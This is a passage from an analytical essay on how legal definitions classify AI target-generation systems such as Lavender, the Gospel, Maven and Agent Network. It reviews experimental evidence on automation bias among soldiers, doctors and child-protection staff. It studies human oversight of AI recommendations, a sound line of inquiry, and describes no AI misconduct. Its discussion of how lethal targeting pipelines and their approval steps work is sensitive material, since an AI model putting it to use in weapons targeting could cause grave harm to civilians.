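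In August, the Colorado Department of Law's *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026) proposed a presumption that software influenced a decision, which the company could disprove. The presumption would apply when three conditions are met. The software must have produced something like a score, ranking or recommendation about the person, or narrowed the options. The decision-maker must have seen this output, or the software must have used it to screen what they saw. The outcome must also be consistent with the output. Fisher Phillips' *Colorado Releases Proposed Rulebook for AI-Assisted Hiring and Employment Decisions* gives the example of a recruiter who looks at a ranked list and hires from the top.

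The department asked for comments on two versions of what a company would have to prove in reply. Under the first, an output is negligible only if its impact was "trifling, trivial, or incidental". The company could show, for example, that the reviewer had recorded an independent judgement before seeing the output. Under the second, an output is negligible if it wasn't a "substantial factor", the phrase from the repealed Act. The company could show that a competent reviewer with authority to decide had studied substantial other information, and that the outcome was consistent with that information.

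A judgement recorded before the officer sees the score is much better evidence, since it comes close to running the experiment with the hidden scores one case at a time. But it takes time, because the officer has to read every file first, and saving that time was probably the reason for buying the software. Consistency with other information is easy to show but proves little, because most loan files contain something that could justify a refusal, and an officer who has just seen a low score is likely to notice it.

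Business groups want the weaker test or an even weaker one. SIFMA's *Proposed Automated Decision-Making Technology and Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules*, a submission from the securities industry, backs the "substantial factor" version and argues that sorting cases for human review isn't material influence. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Colorado ADMT Comments* maintain that a reviewer who frequently agrees with the software can still exercise independent judgement, and that the deciding factor is the reviewer's practical ability and authority to override it.

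The Chamber is right that agreement doesn't prove deference, but its alternative test is too easy to satisfy, because even the tax official who approves everything has the authority to override the classifier. The sorting argument has a similar problem, because the 190 applicants whose CVs nobody read had all been sorted for human review.

An interim draft of the rules followed on 6 October and kept a presumption. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) asked the department on the Chamber's behalf to narrow that presumption. Crenshaw also complained that the department had promised only informally to concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" at first. The privacy group EPIC and two other consumer organisations pressed for stronger rules at the same stage.

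The presumption puts the burden of proof on the party with the data, which New York's law did not do. A company with no record of how its reviewers decide will struggle to rebut the presumption, so even a company that believes it is exempt has a reason to keep records. But the attorney general still has to learn that the software exists and that its output matched the outcome. The law requires companies to keep records and notify people only if their software materially influences decisions, and each company first judges for itself whether its software does. If a company wrongly decides that its ranking tool doesn't, applicants receive no notice and have little reason to complain.

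## How the definitions classify target-generation systems

A regulator can order a company to keep records of how its reviewers decide, but armed forces keep such records secret. As a result, most of what outsiders know about target-generation systems comes from official statements, leaks and journalists' anonymous sources. The best documented systems are Israel's Gospel and Lavender and the American Maven Smart System.

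### The Gospel

The Gospel (*Habsora* in Hebrew) suggests buildings and other structures to attack. The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) first used it in 2021, during an earlier campaign in Gaza. In November 2023, +972 Magazine's *A mass assassination factory* described it based on interviews with seven current and former members of Israel's intelligence services. One said that a person reviews each target before an attack but needn't spend long on it. Another, who had worked in the military's targets division, said superiors judged staff by how many targets they generated.

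Israeli officers had already boasted about the speed of target generation. Aviv Kochavi, a former chief of staff, told an Israeli newspaper that in 2021 the division's "machine" generated 100 new targets a day, whereas staff had at times produced 50 in a year. In a statement on 2 November 2023, the IDF credited the Gospel with "automatic tools to produce targets at a fast pace".

The bombing also sped up. By its own count, the IDF attacked 15,000 targets in the first 35 days of the war, or about 430 a day, compared with about 136 a day in 2021 and between 103 and 122 in 2014. Former officers said the air force ran out of valuable targets after a few weeks or less in those earlier campaigns.

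Software may have removed that limit, but it can't explain the whole increase, because commanders also chose to attack a wider range of targets. Half of the 2,687 targets in the first five days were what the military calls "power targets", such as high-rise blocks. +972 Magazine's sources said the main aim of hitting these was to make civilians put pressure on Hamas.

### Lavender

Lavender marks people instead of buildings. According to +972 Magazine's *Lavender* (2024), which relied on six intelligence officers as sources, the software gives almost everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they are to be a militant. Anyone who scores above a threshold is added to a list of potential targets, which contained 37,000 people at its peak.

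About two weeks into the war, intelligence staff checked a random sample of several hundred of these targets by hand and found that Lavender had identified 90% of them correctly. The officers said the military then let them adopt Lavender's lists without asking why the software had marked someone. For suspected junior militants, the only remaining identity check was to confirm that the target was a man, which one officer did in about 20 seconds by listening to a voice. A separate tool called Where's Daddy? alerted the military when a marked person entered the family home.

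At 20 seconds per name, one officer could check all 37,000 in about 206 hours, or five working weeks. The check would catch a woman Lavender marked by mistake, but not a policeman or a son using his father's old phone.

If the error rate in the sample held for the whole list, Lavender wrongly marked 3,700 people. The real number was probably higher. One senior officer said the military lowered the threshold on days when it ran short of targets. The officer also said that a looser definition of a Hamas operative brought in police and civil defence workers.

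The totals also suggest that the longest lists were less accurate than the sample. At 90% accuracy, a list of 37,000 people would include 33,300 members, but Israel estimated that Hamas had about 30,000 in Gaza. Lavender also covered Palestinian Islamic Jihad, which could account for the difference. Even so, the software would have had to find nearly every member of both groups, although the military hadn't routinely tracked the junior ones before the war.

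It is also unclear what the 90% measured. +972 Magazine describes it in one passage as affiliation with Hamas and in another as membership of its military wing. The difference matters because Hamas also ran Gaza's government, and a clerk in a ministry isn't a lawful target just for working there.

### The Israeli reply and later evidence

The IDF rejects this account. Its spokesman Nadav Shoshani described Lavender as a database for cross-checking information about known operatives, and "not a list of operatives eligible for attack" (UPI, 2024). In a longer statement, last updated in October 2026, the IDF (2024) says that an analyst must independently examine whatever the software suggests, an authorised intelligence officer must approve the target, and an operational commander decides whether to strike. It also rules out using either tool as the sole basis for identifying a target.

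In both accounts, a person authorises each attack, which is what matters for an activation-based definition. The accounts differ on what that person does before authorising it. The IDF mostly describes what its rules require, while the officers describe how they handled junior suspects in the first weeks of the war. Neither account establishes what happened throughout the army, because analysts may not have done the independent analysis the rules require, and the officers are only six anonymous sources. The IDF also denies that its systems select targets autonomously, but this hardly addresses the officers' main complaint that the humans who approved every target added nothing.

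Later research has confirmed parts of this account. Human Rights Watch (2024) established that the Israeli military uses a tool that works like Where's Daddy?. It also analysed a 2023 presentation by an Israeli officer about software for "finding new terrorists", and believes the software was Lavender or built on the same technology.

The method in the presentation is called positive unlabelled learning. The software starts with people whom the military already suspects and a much larger group it has not classified. It looks for characteristics that the suspects share, then scores everyone else by how closely they resemble the suspects. A 2021 book by the commander of Israel's signals intelligence unit suggests possible characteristics, including membership of a chat group with a known militant and frequent changes of phone or address. By the end of November 2023, the war had displaced 1.7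 million people in Gaza, so a change of address had become weak evidence that someone was a militant. Outsiders don't know whether Lavender used that feature or whether the IDF adjusted for it.

*Kill Lists*, in the London Review of Books, reports that the writer's own sources confirmed wide use of Lavender, the Gospel and Where's Daddy? across Gaza. As with the power targets, people set the limit on how many civilian deaths the military would accept, and the reported figure also has some independent support. +972 Magazine put it at 15 or 20 for each junior militant, and the NZ Herald cites a figure of about 15 from Breaking the Silence, an Israeli group that collects soldiers' testimonies.

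Human Rights Watch could not document when and where the military used the tools, or how far it combined them with other intelligence. Nobody has published what share of Lavender's names officers rejected, or how many of the people it marked were attacked by the military. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* argues that outsiders can't fully judge the reported claims without full access to the IDF's systems.

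### The Maven Smart System

More public information exists about what the American system does, though not about how well it works. The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017 to bring AI to its forces, at first mainly to help analysts with drone video. The software company Palantir took over from Google, which left in 2018 after protests by its employees. The Maven Smart System, the project's main software platform, combines satellite images, drone video, intercepted signals and other sources on a shared map. US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, fed 179 data sources into it in 2024, according to CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*.

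In the Pentagon's demonstrations of Maven, image-recognition software draws a yellow box around a possible target. A user selects it, and another algorithm proposes and ranks aircraft or other weapons that could strike it, taking account of distance, fuel and time. The user picks one, orders the strike and watches the result on the same screen. Maven therefore describes possible targets, recommends weapons and passes on orders, and one person can take a target through most of the targeting cycle without changing programs. Staff used to move the same information by hand between eight or nine systems.

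The best-known figure for Maven's effect comes from exercises the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps held in 2023 and 2024. An assessment quoted by CSIS found that about 20 people using Maven matched the performance of the more than 2,000 people in the targeting cell of the 2003 Iraq war. The comparison is between an exercise and a real invasion, in which mistakes had consequences and the enemy was trying to hide.

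A hundredfold cut in staff may reduce human judgement by much less than a hundredfold. Drew Cukor, Project Maven's founding director, recalled that before such software, staff spent 97% of their time gathering data and 3% analysing it. If that was true of the Iraq cell, its 2,000 members did as much analysis as 60 full-time analysts. Twenty people could do a third as much if software gathered all their data. That is still a large reduction, and it leaves fewer people who might notice a mistake. CSIS says Maven can speed up decisions without loss of rigour, but cites no error rates for either cell.

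### Maven in the Iran war

The United States and Israel began bombing Iran on 28 February 2026. American forces used Maven to help strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that senior officials said they had relied on Maven to identify top-priority targets and help choose weapons. After three weeks, the campaign had settled at 300 to 500 targets a day. The Pentagon and Palantir declined to comment on Maven's performance in the war, according to Al-Monitor (2026).

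Planners probably prepared much of the first day's list beforehand. Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM* (2026) describes how American intelligence staff build a database of thousands of possible targets and a list of places not to strike. Other staff then match weapons to targets, a lawyer advises, and planners write the orders. Pentagon policy still requires humans to select every target. RTÉ reported that Admiral Brad Cooper, who leads Central Command, said humans would always make the final decisions but AI could reduce processes that take hours or days to seconds.

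Reports differ on what Anthropic's language model Claude did within Maven. The Decoder's *US military uses Anthropic's Claude for AI-driven strike planning in Iran war* cites a Washington Post report that the system suggested and ranked hundreds of targets and gave their coordinates. Defense One describes Claude as an add-on that helps other parts of Maven work together and doesn't directly recommend targets. Both accounts can be right if other components produced the targets and Claude helped staff to query and organise them. In that case, Claude is part of a target-generation system if one classifies the whole pipeline, but not if one classifies the model alone.

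On the first day of the war, a Tomahawk missile hit a girls' school in the Iranian city of Minab and killed about 175 people. The Pentagon's preliminary investigation found that the building had been part of a neighbouring military base until it was fenced off between 2013 and 2016. The Defense Intelligence Agency apparently missed the change, so the school stayed in its data as a military site and became a target.

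Defense One takes this as a sign that Maven lets staff move faster than they can verify. That may be true, but an out-of-date record could also mislead staff who work slowly, and the public findings don't establish whether any software nominated the school. The findings do show that a person's final approval doesn't help much if that person relies on the same wrong record. The human decisions that mattered included the failure to update an entry several years earlier, which no definition based on activation or capability would examine.

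### Agent Network

In June 2026 the Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War (DOW), announced Agent Network in *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*. The system is a set of AI agents that continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and present commanders with options "within seconds". Palantir and a smaller company, Lumbra, supply the technology, and the Pentagon is developing it with its commands for the Pacific, Latin America and Europe. The announcement says that Agent Network "does not autonomously select or strike targets".

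The claim about selecting is less simple than the claim about striking, because an agent that proposes a particular missile launcher arguably selects it under the Pentagon's 2023 glossary. The approval version of the drone software arguably selects its vehicle in the same way. Neither system is an autonomous weapon, because neither attacks without a person.

Continuous scanning gives the commander less control over which subjects are raised. A commander who asks for options on a bridge has chosen the subject, but an agent that watches every feed can raise subjects nobody asked about and pass over others. If it finds 50 developments in an hour and presents four, the commander doesn't see its decisions to leave out the other 46. The Pentagon has promised rigorous testing but has published no results, and it hasn't disclosed how the agents choose what to present.

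In Defense One's *Agentic-AI tools aim to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’*, a Pentagon intelligence security official who doesn't work directly on the programme said that tracking the performance of every agent in the department is a major challenge, and thought that governing them all would be nearly impossible. The official was talking about agents of every kind, many of which staff build for themselves, so the remark isn't evidence of a fault in Agent Network.

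### What Anthropic refused

The February 2026 dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon shows how a supplier's limit on "fully autonomous weapons" can be contested. Anthropic's contract had excluded the use of Claude for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. During a renegotiation, the Pentagon demanded the right to "any lawful use", which would have included autonomous weapons because American policy allows them after a review.

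Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused the Pentagon's demands two days before the Iran war began. His *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026) defined fully autonomous weapons as ones that remove people from the loop "entirely" and automate both the choice of target and the attack. He objected mainly that current models are too unreliable for this and that such weapons can't match the judgement of trained troops. He supported partially autonomous weapons, and said the military already used Claude for work that included intelligence analysis and operational planning. Fortune's *Dario Amodei says he cannot in good conscience bow to Pentagon's demands* (2026) reported that Anthropic also thought the Pentagon's latest contract language had made "virtually no progress" on the company's two exceptions.

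The Pentagon then labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk, which requires the department's vendors to remove Claude from products they use in Pentagon work. President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Claude within six months. Anthropic challenged the label in court, with mixed early results. Claude was still in Maven when the bombing of Iran began.

Anthropic's terms permitted helping staff to sort and prioritise targets if a person selected each one, whether that person took an hour or 20 seconds. Amodei's definition is narrower than the Pentagon's. Under the Pentagon's directive, a gun that fires by itself while a supervisor holds an abort button is autonomous. Amodei's phrase about taking humans out of the loop entirely, read literally, might not cover that gun.

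Amodei's objection about reliability is harder to confine to weapons that fire by themselves. A model too unreliable to choose a target alone may also be too unreliable to recommend one, unless the person receiving the recommendation catches its mistakes. The exclusion therefore depends on troops using the judgement Amodei credits them with, and Lavender's critics say Israeli officers did not use it.

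A supplier has practical reasons to accept that assumption. It can ask whether a customer plans to connect its model to a weapon that needs no human approval. But it would have to watch officers at work on classified networks to exclude recommendations they approve too readily, and no armed force is likely to allow that. The Pentagon could also object, with some reason, that a private company shouldn't supervise how commanders decide. Amodei accepted that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions.

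### The systems against four tests

The Harpy contrasts with these systems. Its crew launches it towards an area, where it circles until it detects a radar signal of a type it has stored, then dives into the source. The table applies each definition to the four target-generation systems and the Harpy, and shows which fact decides each answer and whether that fact is public.

| System | Activation | Capability | Spread along the chain | Influence |
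|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gospel | No: a commander decides on each strike. Public. | Probably not: no known link lets it launch a weapon. Partly public. | Unclear: how closely analysts examine its suggestions. Disputed. | Unclear: how many suggestions analysts reject. Not public. |
| Lavender | No: a person approves each target. Public. | Probably not: no known link lets it launch a weapon. Partly public. | Yes, if officers checked only that the target was a man. Disputed. | Yes, if officers approved nearly every man on the list. Disputed. |
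| Maven | No: a user selects the target and orders the strike. Public. | Unclear: whether it can send an order without a user. Not public. | Unclear: how often staff change its detections and rankings. Not public. | Unclear: what staff would have chosen without it. Not public. |
| Agent Network | No: commanders choose among the options. Official statement only. | Unclear: which tools the agents can call. Not public. | Unclear: what the agents leave out. Not public. | Unclear: how often commanders reject the options. Not public. |
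| Harpy | Yes: it needs no input after launch. Public. | Yes: it can find and attack a radar alone. Public. | No: one machine takes all the remaining steps. Public. | Yes: no human decision follows the detection. Public. |

Only the activation test classifies every system definitively. Even Human Rights Watch, which has long campaigned for a treaty banning autonomous weapons, concludes that the Israeli tools are not autonomous weapon systems, because a human decides on and carries out each attack separately. But it thinks they raise similar problems.

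The definite answers partly reflect what governments like to publish. An army reveals little by announcing that a human approves every target, but it would reveal much more by releasing the number of targets its officers rejected. The disputed flights of the Kargu-2 drone in Libya also show that outsiders can't always establish whether a weapon acted alone.

Maven is the hardest case for a capability-based definition. The software already connects a detection to a strike order, so a user's clicks may be all that prevents one from leading automatically to the other, as in the approval version of the drone software. If an administrator could remove the requirement for those clicks, Maven and the weapons linked to it might together be capable of selecting and engaging a target. The Geneva text doesn't specify whether such latent capability counts, and no public information establishes whether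 Maven has it.

Lavender's inclusion under the decision-chain definition rests on several automated steps. According to the officers, software supplied the name, reported when the person was at home and estimated how many civilians were in the house. London Review of Books describes a similar sequence, in which Lavender lists people and the Gospel is used to try to locate their homes. But officers set the threshold, and commanders decided to bomb junior militants at home and chose how many civilian deaths to accept. Even in the critics' account, the machines had much more influence over who was killed than over whether the military would attack such people.

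### Errors in both directions

The strangest result of activation-based definitions is that they count the Harpy as autonomous but not Lavender, even though the Harpy attacks a narrow class of objects that few civilians own and Lavender marked up to 37,000 people. Including the Harpy is easier to defend, since nobody checks whether a radar stands beside a hospital before the drone dives. Excluding Lavender is a serious error if the officers' account is right, because rules written for machines that select targets would then not cover a system that selected thousands of them. If the IDF's account is right, analysts selected the targets and the exclusion is correct.

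A definition based on capability also excludes Lavender and the Gospel, since neither can fire anything, but it covers a Patriot battery whose crew only ever uses manual mode. Counting latent capability might bring in Maven, but also many remotely piloted drones.

Testing for autonomy along the whole decision chain reverses these results. This test would probably cover Lavender, and it would direct attention to the old database entry behind the Minab strike. However, it could also cover a careful staff that uses Maven and checks every detection, because the pipeline would contain the same automated steps. And it would miss the Harpy, one of the clearest examples of an autonomous weapon, because the Harpy's autonomy is concentrated in one machine. It therefore makes more sense for a treaty to add this test to the existing definitions than to replace them with it.

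An influence-based definition would cover the Harpy and, on the officers' account, Lavender. That result is closer to what most people would expect. But as with the tax office's classifier, the definition could wrongly treat an accurate system as suspect, and reviewers could get around it by making a few random rejections.

A system's classification under this test can also change with how people use it. In +972 Magazine's account, Lavender was an auxiliary tool until about two weeks into the war, when the sample check led the military to tell officers to treat its output almost as an order. The test would have started to cover the software when the military gave that instruction, without any change to the code. A legal review before the war would have examined Lavender only as an auxiliary tool.

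## What a human approver changes: the evidence

The Israeli military and its critics disagree about what officers did before they approved Lavender's targets. The same question arises for every system with an approval step. An activation-based definition that excludes these systems misses little if approvers judge each recommendation independently, but if they mostly just approve what the system recommends, it leaves out systems that in practice select their own targets.

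Reversal rates alone don't show whether reviewers are exercising judgement, because a reviewer could reject claims at random, as the tax official did. Reviewers who reject wrong recommendations more often than right ones are exercising judgement, which supports the defenders of the activation line. If reviewers approve nearly everything, or reject right and wrong recommendations equally often, the result supports the critics.

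Reviewers can also show algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject a machine's advice even when the evidence favours it. An operator who rejects two thirds of the drone software's targets, right and wrong alike, has a large effect on the outcome, so it is correct to call the system decision support, even though the operator doesn't make the targeting more accurate.

### Identifying aircraft

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) tested 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether each pictured aircraft belonged to their own side or the enemy. They then received advice from a supposed AI or human analyst, which was right or wrong at random, and could change their answer.

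How often people changed their answer after AI advice varied with their knowledge of AI and experience using it. The estimated rate was 20% for those with the least background, 25% for those with somewhat more, and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn think that people with a little background know enough to trust AI but not enough to see its limits.

These rates measure reliance, which isn't always a mistake, since switching to correct advice is sensible. Participants had identified only 2.65 of five practice pictures correctly on average, hardly better than tossing a coin, so many of them had little reason to stick with their first answer.

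In May 2025 the researchers gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compares the cadets with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier survey. In the easier rounds with AI advice, whether correct or not, cadets switched to a wrong answer 3.9% of the time and the public 9.0%. When the advice was wrong, the adjusted estimates are about 8% for cadets and 18% for the public.

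The cadets' training may explain the difference, but the study can't establish that. The cadets were volunteers and took the test three years after the public did. They were also better at the task, getting 77% of practice pictures right, although the difference remained after a statistical adjustment for this. Background in AI, which had mattered in the larger survey, had no significant effect in the comparison.

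Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of these rounds, and conclude that aversion was much more common than automation bias. That figure probably exaggerates the aversion. The analysis was supposed to cover only rounds in which the AI contradicted the participant's first answer, but it includes 516 of the cadets' easier rounds. The cadets completed 1,180 easier rounds and had AI advice in about 44% of them, or roughly 519. The AI can't have contradicted them in almost all of those. If the analysis included rounds in which the AI agreed with a cadet, it would have counted a cadet who kept a correct answer as rejecting correct advice.

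### Simulated strikes

*Black Box Warfare* (2026), published in the Journal of Conflict Resolution in July, is more directly relevant to the dispute about Lavender. Its abstract, which Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026) reproduces, describes two experiments in which 2,015 Israeli military personnel used a close replica of a real AI targeting system. The participants showed algorithm aversion, especially when a strike would cause high collateral damage, and no general automation bias.

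*The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (Shereshevsky, 2026) appears to describe the same research. Participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from software, but the difference disappeared when they received more detailed information. Shereshevsky, a law lecturer who ran the experiment with two colleagues, criticizes legal scholars for often assuming automation bias in targeting without evidence, but also warns that this is a single study with clear limitations.

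This result counts against the idea that soldiers automatically defer to software. But the experiment compared advice from officers with advice from software, not right advice with wrong advice. If participants approved 90% of the strikes that officers recommended and 80% of those that software recommended, they would show algorithm aversion but still approve most of the software's recommendations. If more detail made them approve more of the software's strikes, that is an improvement only if those strikes were lawful and the detail was true.

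An earlier experiment suggested the opposite. In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024) asked people to tell enemy combatants from civilians in a simulation, then had a robot disagree with them at random. Participants reversed their identifications and their decisions about killing, even though the robot's objections were uninformative. The images were deliberately hard to judge, so participants had little evidence of their own to weigh against the robot's opinion.

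People's own accounts of such decisions are less useful, because few people would say they had followed advice blindly. In *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of advice on military ethical dilemmas, participants often questioned whether a robot could understand morality, and none mentioned following it blindly.

### Doctors and language models

Medical researchers have run some of the clearest experiments on how people review language model output, because they can plant errors and score the answers. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. Its 44 doctors had all completed a 20-hour AI course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. For half the doctors, three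 of the six recommendations contained deliberate errors.

Doctors who received error-free recommendations scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those who received recommendations with errors in half the cases scored 73.3%. The difference was 14 percentage points after adjustment, and it may have been about 28 points on the cases with errors. According to NEJM Clinician, about 70% of the doctors consulted the model, so the average includes some who never saw the errors.

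Many of these doctors accepted wrong advice, even though they had more than 12 minutes per case, no obligation to use the software and recent training in its faults. The trial doesn't show that they would have done better without the model, because the comparison group received correct advice from it. In a separate simulation with 223 healthcare professionals, described in *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, incorrect AI advice reduced accuracy below what people achieved unaided.

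Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested a remedy in a follow-up trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. They gave 72 doctors recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, again with errors in three of six cases. Half the doctors also saw the model's general accuracy and a traffic light for each case, based on ratings by three other language models. These doctors scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the rest, although the true benefit could plausibly be anywhere from 1.4 to 13.9 points. The traffic light also meant that software influenced which cases received scrutiny, and it could show green for a wrong recommendation if the other models made the same mistake as ChatGPT.

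In the trial reported in *A large language model for complex cardiology care*, cardiologists found clinically significant false statements in 6.5% of the answers from AMIE, a medical language model. A cardiologist overseeing AMIE usually identified these statements, and the two together made fewer errors overall. This is good evidence that experts can improve a model's output. But the 6.5% includes only what cardiologists noticed, so it would leave out any convincing falsehood they missed. Studies that plant errors avoid this problem because the researchers know how many there are.

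Reviewers also need to recognise when they don't know enough to decide. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports an experiment in which people who received AI advice became less willing to give that answer, even when the advice was wrong and they had an incentive to be accurate. The researchers chose questions that the AI would almost always get wrong, so the effect may differ with a reliable system. For a targeting officer, saying "I don't know" would normally mean holding the strike and asking for another drone flight.

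### Child-protection staff in Allegheny County

The best-known case of reviewers correcting software involves a fault in a real system. Since August 2016, staff on the child-protection hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, have seen a risk score from 1 to 20 for most calls when deciding whether to send an investigator. For children with the highest predicted risk of removal from home, the software marks an investigation as mandatory, and staff need a supervisor's approval to decline it.

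After the launch, a technical fault fed wrong data into some scores. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) calculated the correct scores and compared them with the scores staff had seen and the decisions they had made. Staff investigated 66% of the cases marked for mandatory investigation, but only 57% of those marked by mistake. They therefore overrode the software more often when it was wrong, even though this required a supervisor's approval.

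Staff were better at spotting scores that were too low. Among cases with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60% of those that should have scored higher and about 30% of the others. Investigators later opened a case for more than half of the families they visited in the first group, compared with 15% in the second, which suggests that staff had noticed real danger.

Staff only partly corrected the software's errors. They still investigated most of the wrongly flagged cases, compared with about 45% of cases overall, and they didn't clearly correct mid-range scores that were too high. Many of the errors were also small. Neither blind obedience nor a general dislike of the software explains why staff overrode it more often when its inputs were wrong.

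Later work on the same county mostly supports this account. Fogliato and De-Arteaga (2022) found smaller racial and socioeconomic disparities in the decisions staff made with the tool than the tool would have produced alone. Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues (2022) reached a similar conclusion about race in *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities"*, using updated data from the county. *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* (2023) reports that staff had received little information about how the tool worked and considered it unreliable. Their distrust may have kept them alert.

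*Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) provides stronger evidence from a randomised trial in another American county. The trial covered 4,681 reports of suspected abuse or neglect. Teams of about five social workers discussed each report, and for a random selection of families they could also consult a risk score. They looked at the score in at least 73% of the decisions where it was available.

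Teams with access to the score didn't investigate more families overall or more of the children with high scores. But hospital admissions for injuries fell by 21% among the children in their cases. Notes of the discussions suggest that the score helped teams concentrate on things it didn't capture, such as a recent change in the family. The county couldn't legally let the software decide alone, so Grimon and Mills estimated what would have happened if it had, and found that the teams probably did better.

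### When doctors click warnings away

Doctors override most of the drug-safety alerts they see. Prescribing software shows such an alert when, for example, two medicines may interact, and a doctor who thinks the warning doesn't apply can dismiss it and continue. If the patient has safely taken both medicines for years, the doctor learns little from another warning. Human-factors research reviewed in *Trusting the Tool* (2026) has found that false alarms are a common reason why people stop relying on automation.

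High override rates show that people don't always follow machines, but they don't prove that people review alerts carefully. Suppose five of every 100 alerts flag a dangerous prescription, and a doctor dismisses 90. If the doctor has read them all, the ten not dismissed may include all five important ones. If the doctor dismisses alerts out of habit, four or five of the dangerous prescriptions will probably go through.

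An alert also differs from a recommendation to attack because it interrupts a plan the doctor has already made, and dismissing it lets the doctor carry on. On a targeting screen, the software supplies the plan, and the easiest click may be the one that accepts it. The same habit of clicking through that leads doctors to override alerts could therefore lead operators to approve attacks.

### What moves reviewers

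Independent information seems to matter most. De-Arteaga and colleagues believe the Allegheny staff caught errors because they could still hear the caller's account and open the original records, which were correct even when the score wasn't. The staff had also learned to judge cases before the software arrived. New staff who have always had a score might not develop that skill.

In +972 Magazine's account of Lavender, the officers could check only whether the target was a man, so more time might not have helped much without more evidence. A second source doesn't help if it relies on the same faulty record, which was apparently the problem at Minab.

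Explanations are a weaker substitute. According to *Trusting the Tool*, they can increase over-reliance, but they reduce it when checking the answer is easier than working it out alone. For example, an approver who sees a photograph of a tractor can easily tell when its label is wrong, but may find a paragraph about why someone's phone calls resemble a militant's convincing even though it is impossible to check.

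The time an approver has also matters, but less simply than the debate about Lavender suggests. Cadets with ten seconds did fairly well because the picture showed the distinguishing features, while the doctors in Pakistan made serious errors with more than 12 minutes. Child-protection staff have minutes. Opinio Juris' *Testing the Limits* (2026) and others repeat a report of 20 seconds per name for Lavender, but Kahn and colleagues consider that report probably incorrect.

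The effect of volume depends partly on whether approving one case leaves less capacity for others. Allegheny investigated about 45% of cases both before and after it introduced the score, probably because it had no staff for more. Each investigation used up a visit that another child might need, so staff had a reason to say no. Former officers said that in Gaza the air force used to run out of targets before it ran out of capacity to strike. An officer in that position can approve a doubtful name without giving up a better one.

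An approver who disagrees with a system may face extra work or a superior's displeasure. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 people checked suggestions labelled as coming from an AI. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when the correction took extra effort. In Allegheny, staff overrode about a third of the mandatory cases even though they needed a supervisor's approval, but a commander's displeasure would presumably deter people more than having to get approval.

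Reviewers sometimes defer because their organisation tells them to. Kahn and colleagues point out that if an army's procedures require staff to trust software more than its accuracy justifies, the error is the organisation's rather than the result of an individual's automation bias. The reported instruction to treat Lavender's output almost as an order would be an example. Officers who would resist bad advice in an experiment might still obey that instruction.

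Feedback can make reviewers either complacent or suspicious. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an older experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from a supposed AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestions were wrong, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers, and from 82.3% to 45.5% among the most experienced. Officers may have become similarly complacent about Lavender, which they adopted after a sample check found it 90% accurate.

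People who repeatedly see software make the same mistake rely on it less, even if it is still better than they are. Regular feedback on individual decisions ought to bring trust closer to the software's real accuracy, but targeting staff may rarely get it. A doctor can find out that a diagnosis was wrong when the patient returns, but an officer who approved an attack on a man wrongly marked as a militant may never learn of the mistake, particularly if the army's records still describe him as one.

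People also rely less on software if they have to decide before they see its recommendation. In both aircraft experiments, participants gave their own answer before they received any advice. The experiments may therefore underestimate how much staff defer when they see the software's choice first, as operators do in the approval version of the drone software. Colorado's proposed rules would reward companies for having people decide first, though this takes more time.

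Activation-based definitions include none of these conditions. That omission matters little where operators have a live video feed and permission to refuse, but it matters a great deal where they have only a set of coordinates and a quota.

### From experiments to war

Most experiments involve people with little at stake. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) reviewed 22 studies of how people rely on AI and found that 20 had used lay people or online workers. An online worker who earns more by finishing quickly has a good reason to accept a suggestion. In *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025), nine studies found automation bias and four didn't. The four that didn't had all tested experts on tasks that fitted their work. A few of the nine had done the same, and their evidence of bias was much weaker.

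This suggests that laboratory results exaggerate how readily professionals defer. But the doctors in Pakistan and the radiologists were also professionals working on realistic cases, and they were badly misled. War also adds fatigue, fear, anger and pressure from superiors, which a short experiment can't reproduce. The direction of their effect isn't obvious, because someone who is afraid of missing a threat may approve too much, while someone who expects an investigation may approve too little.

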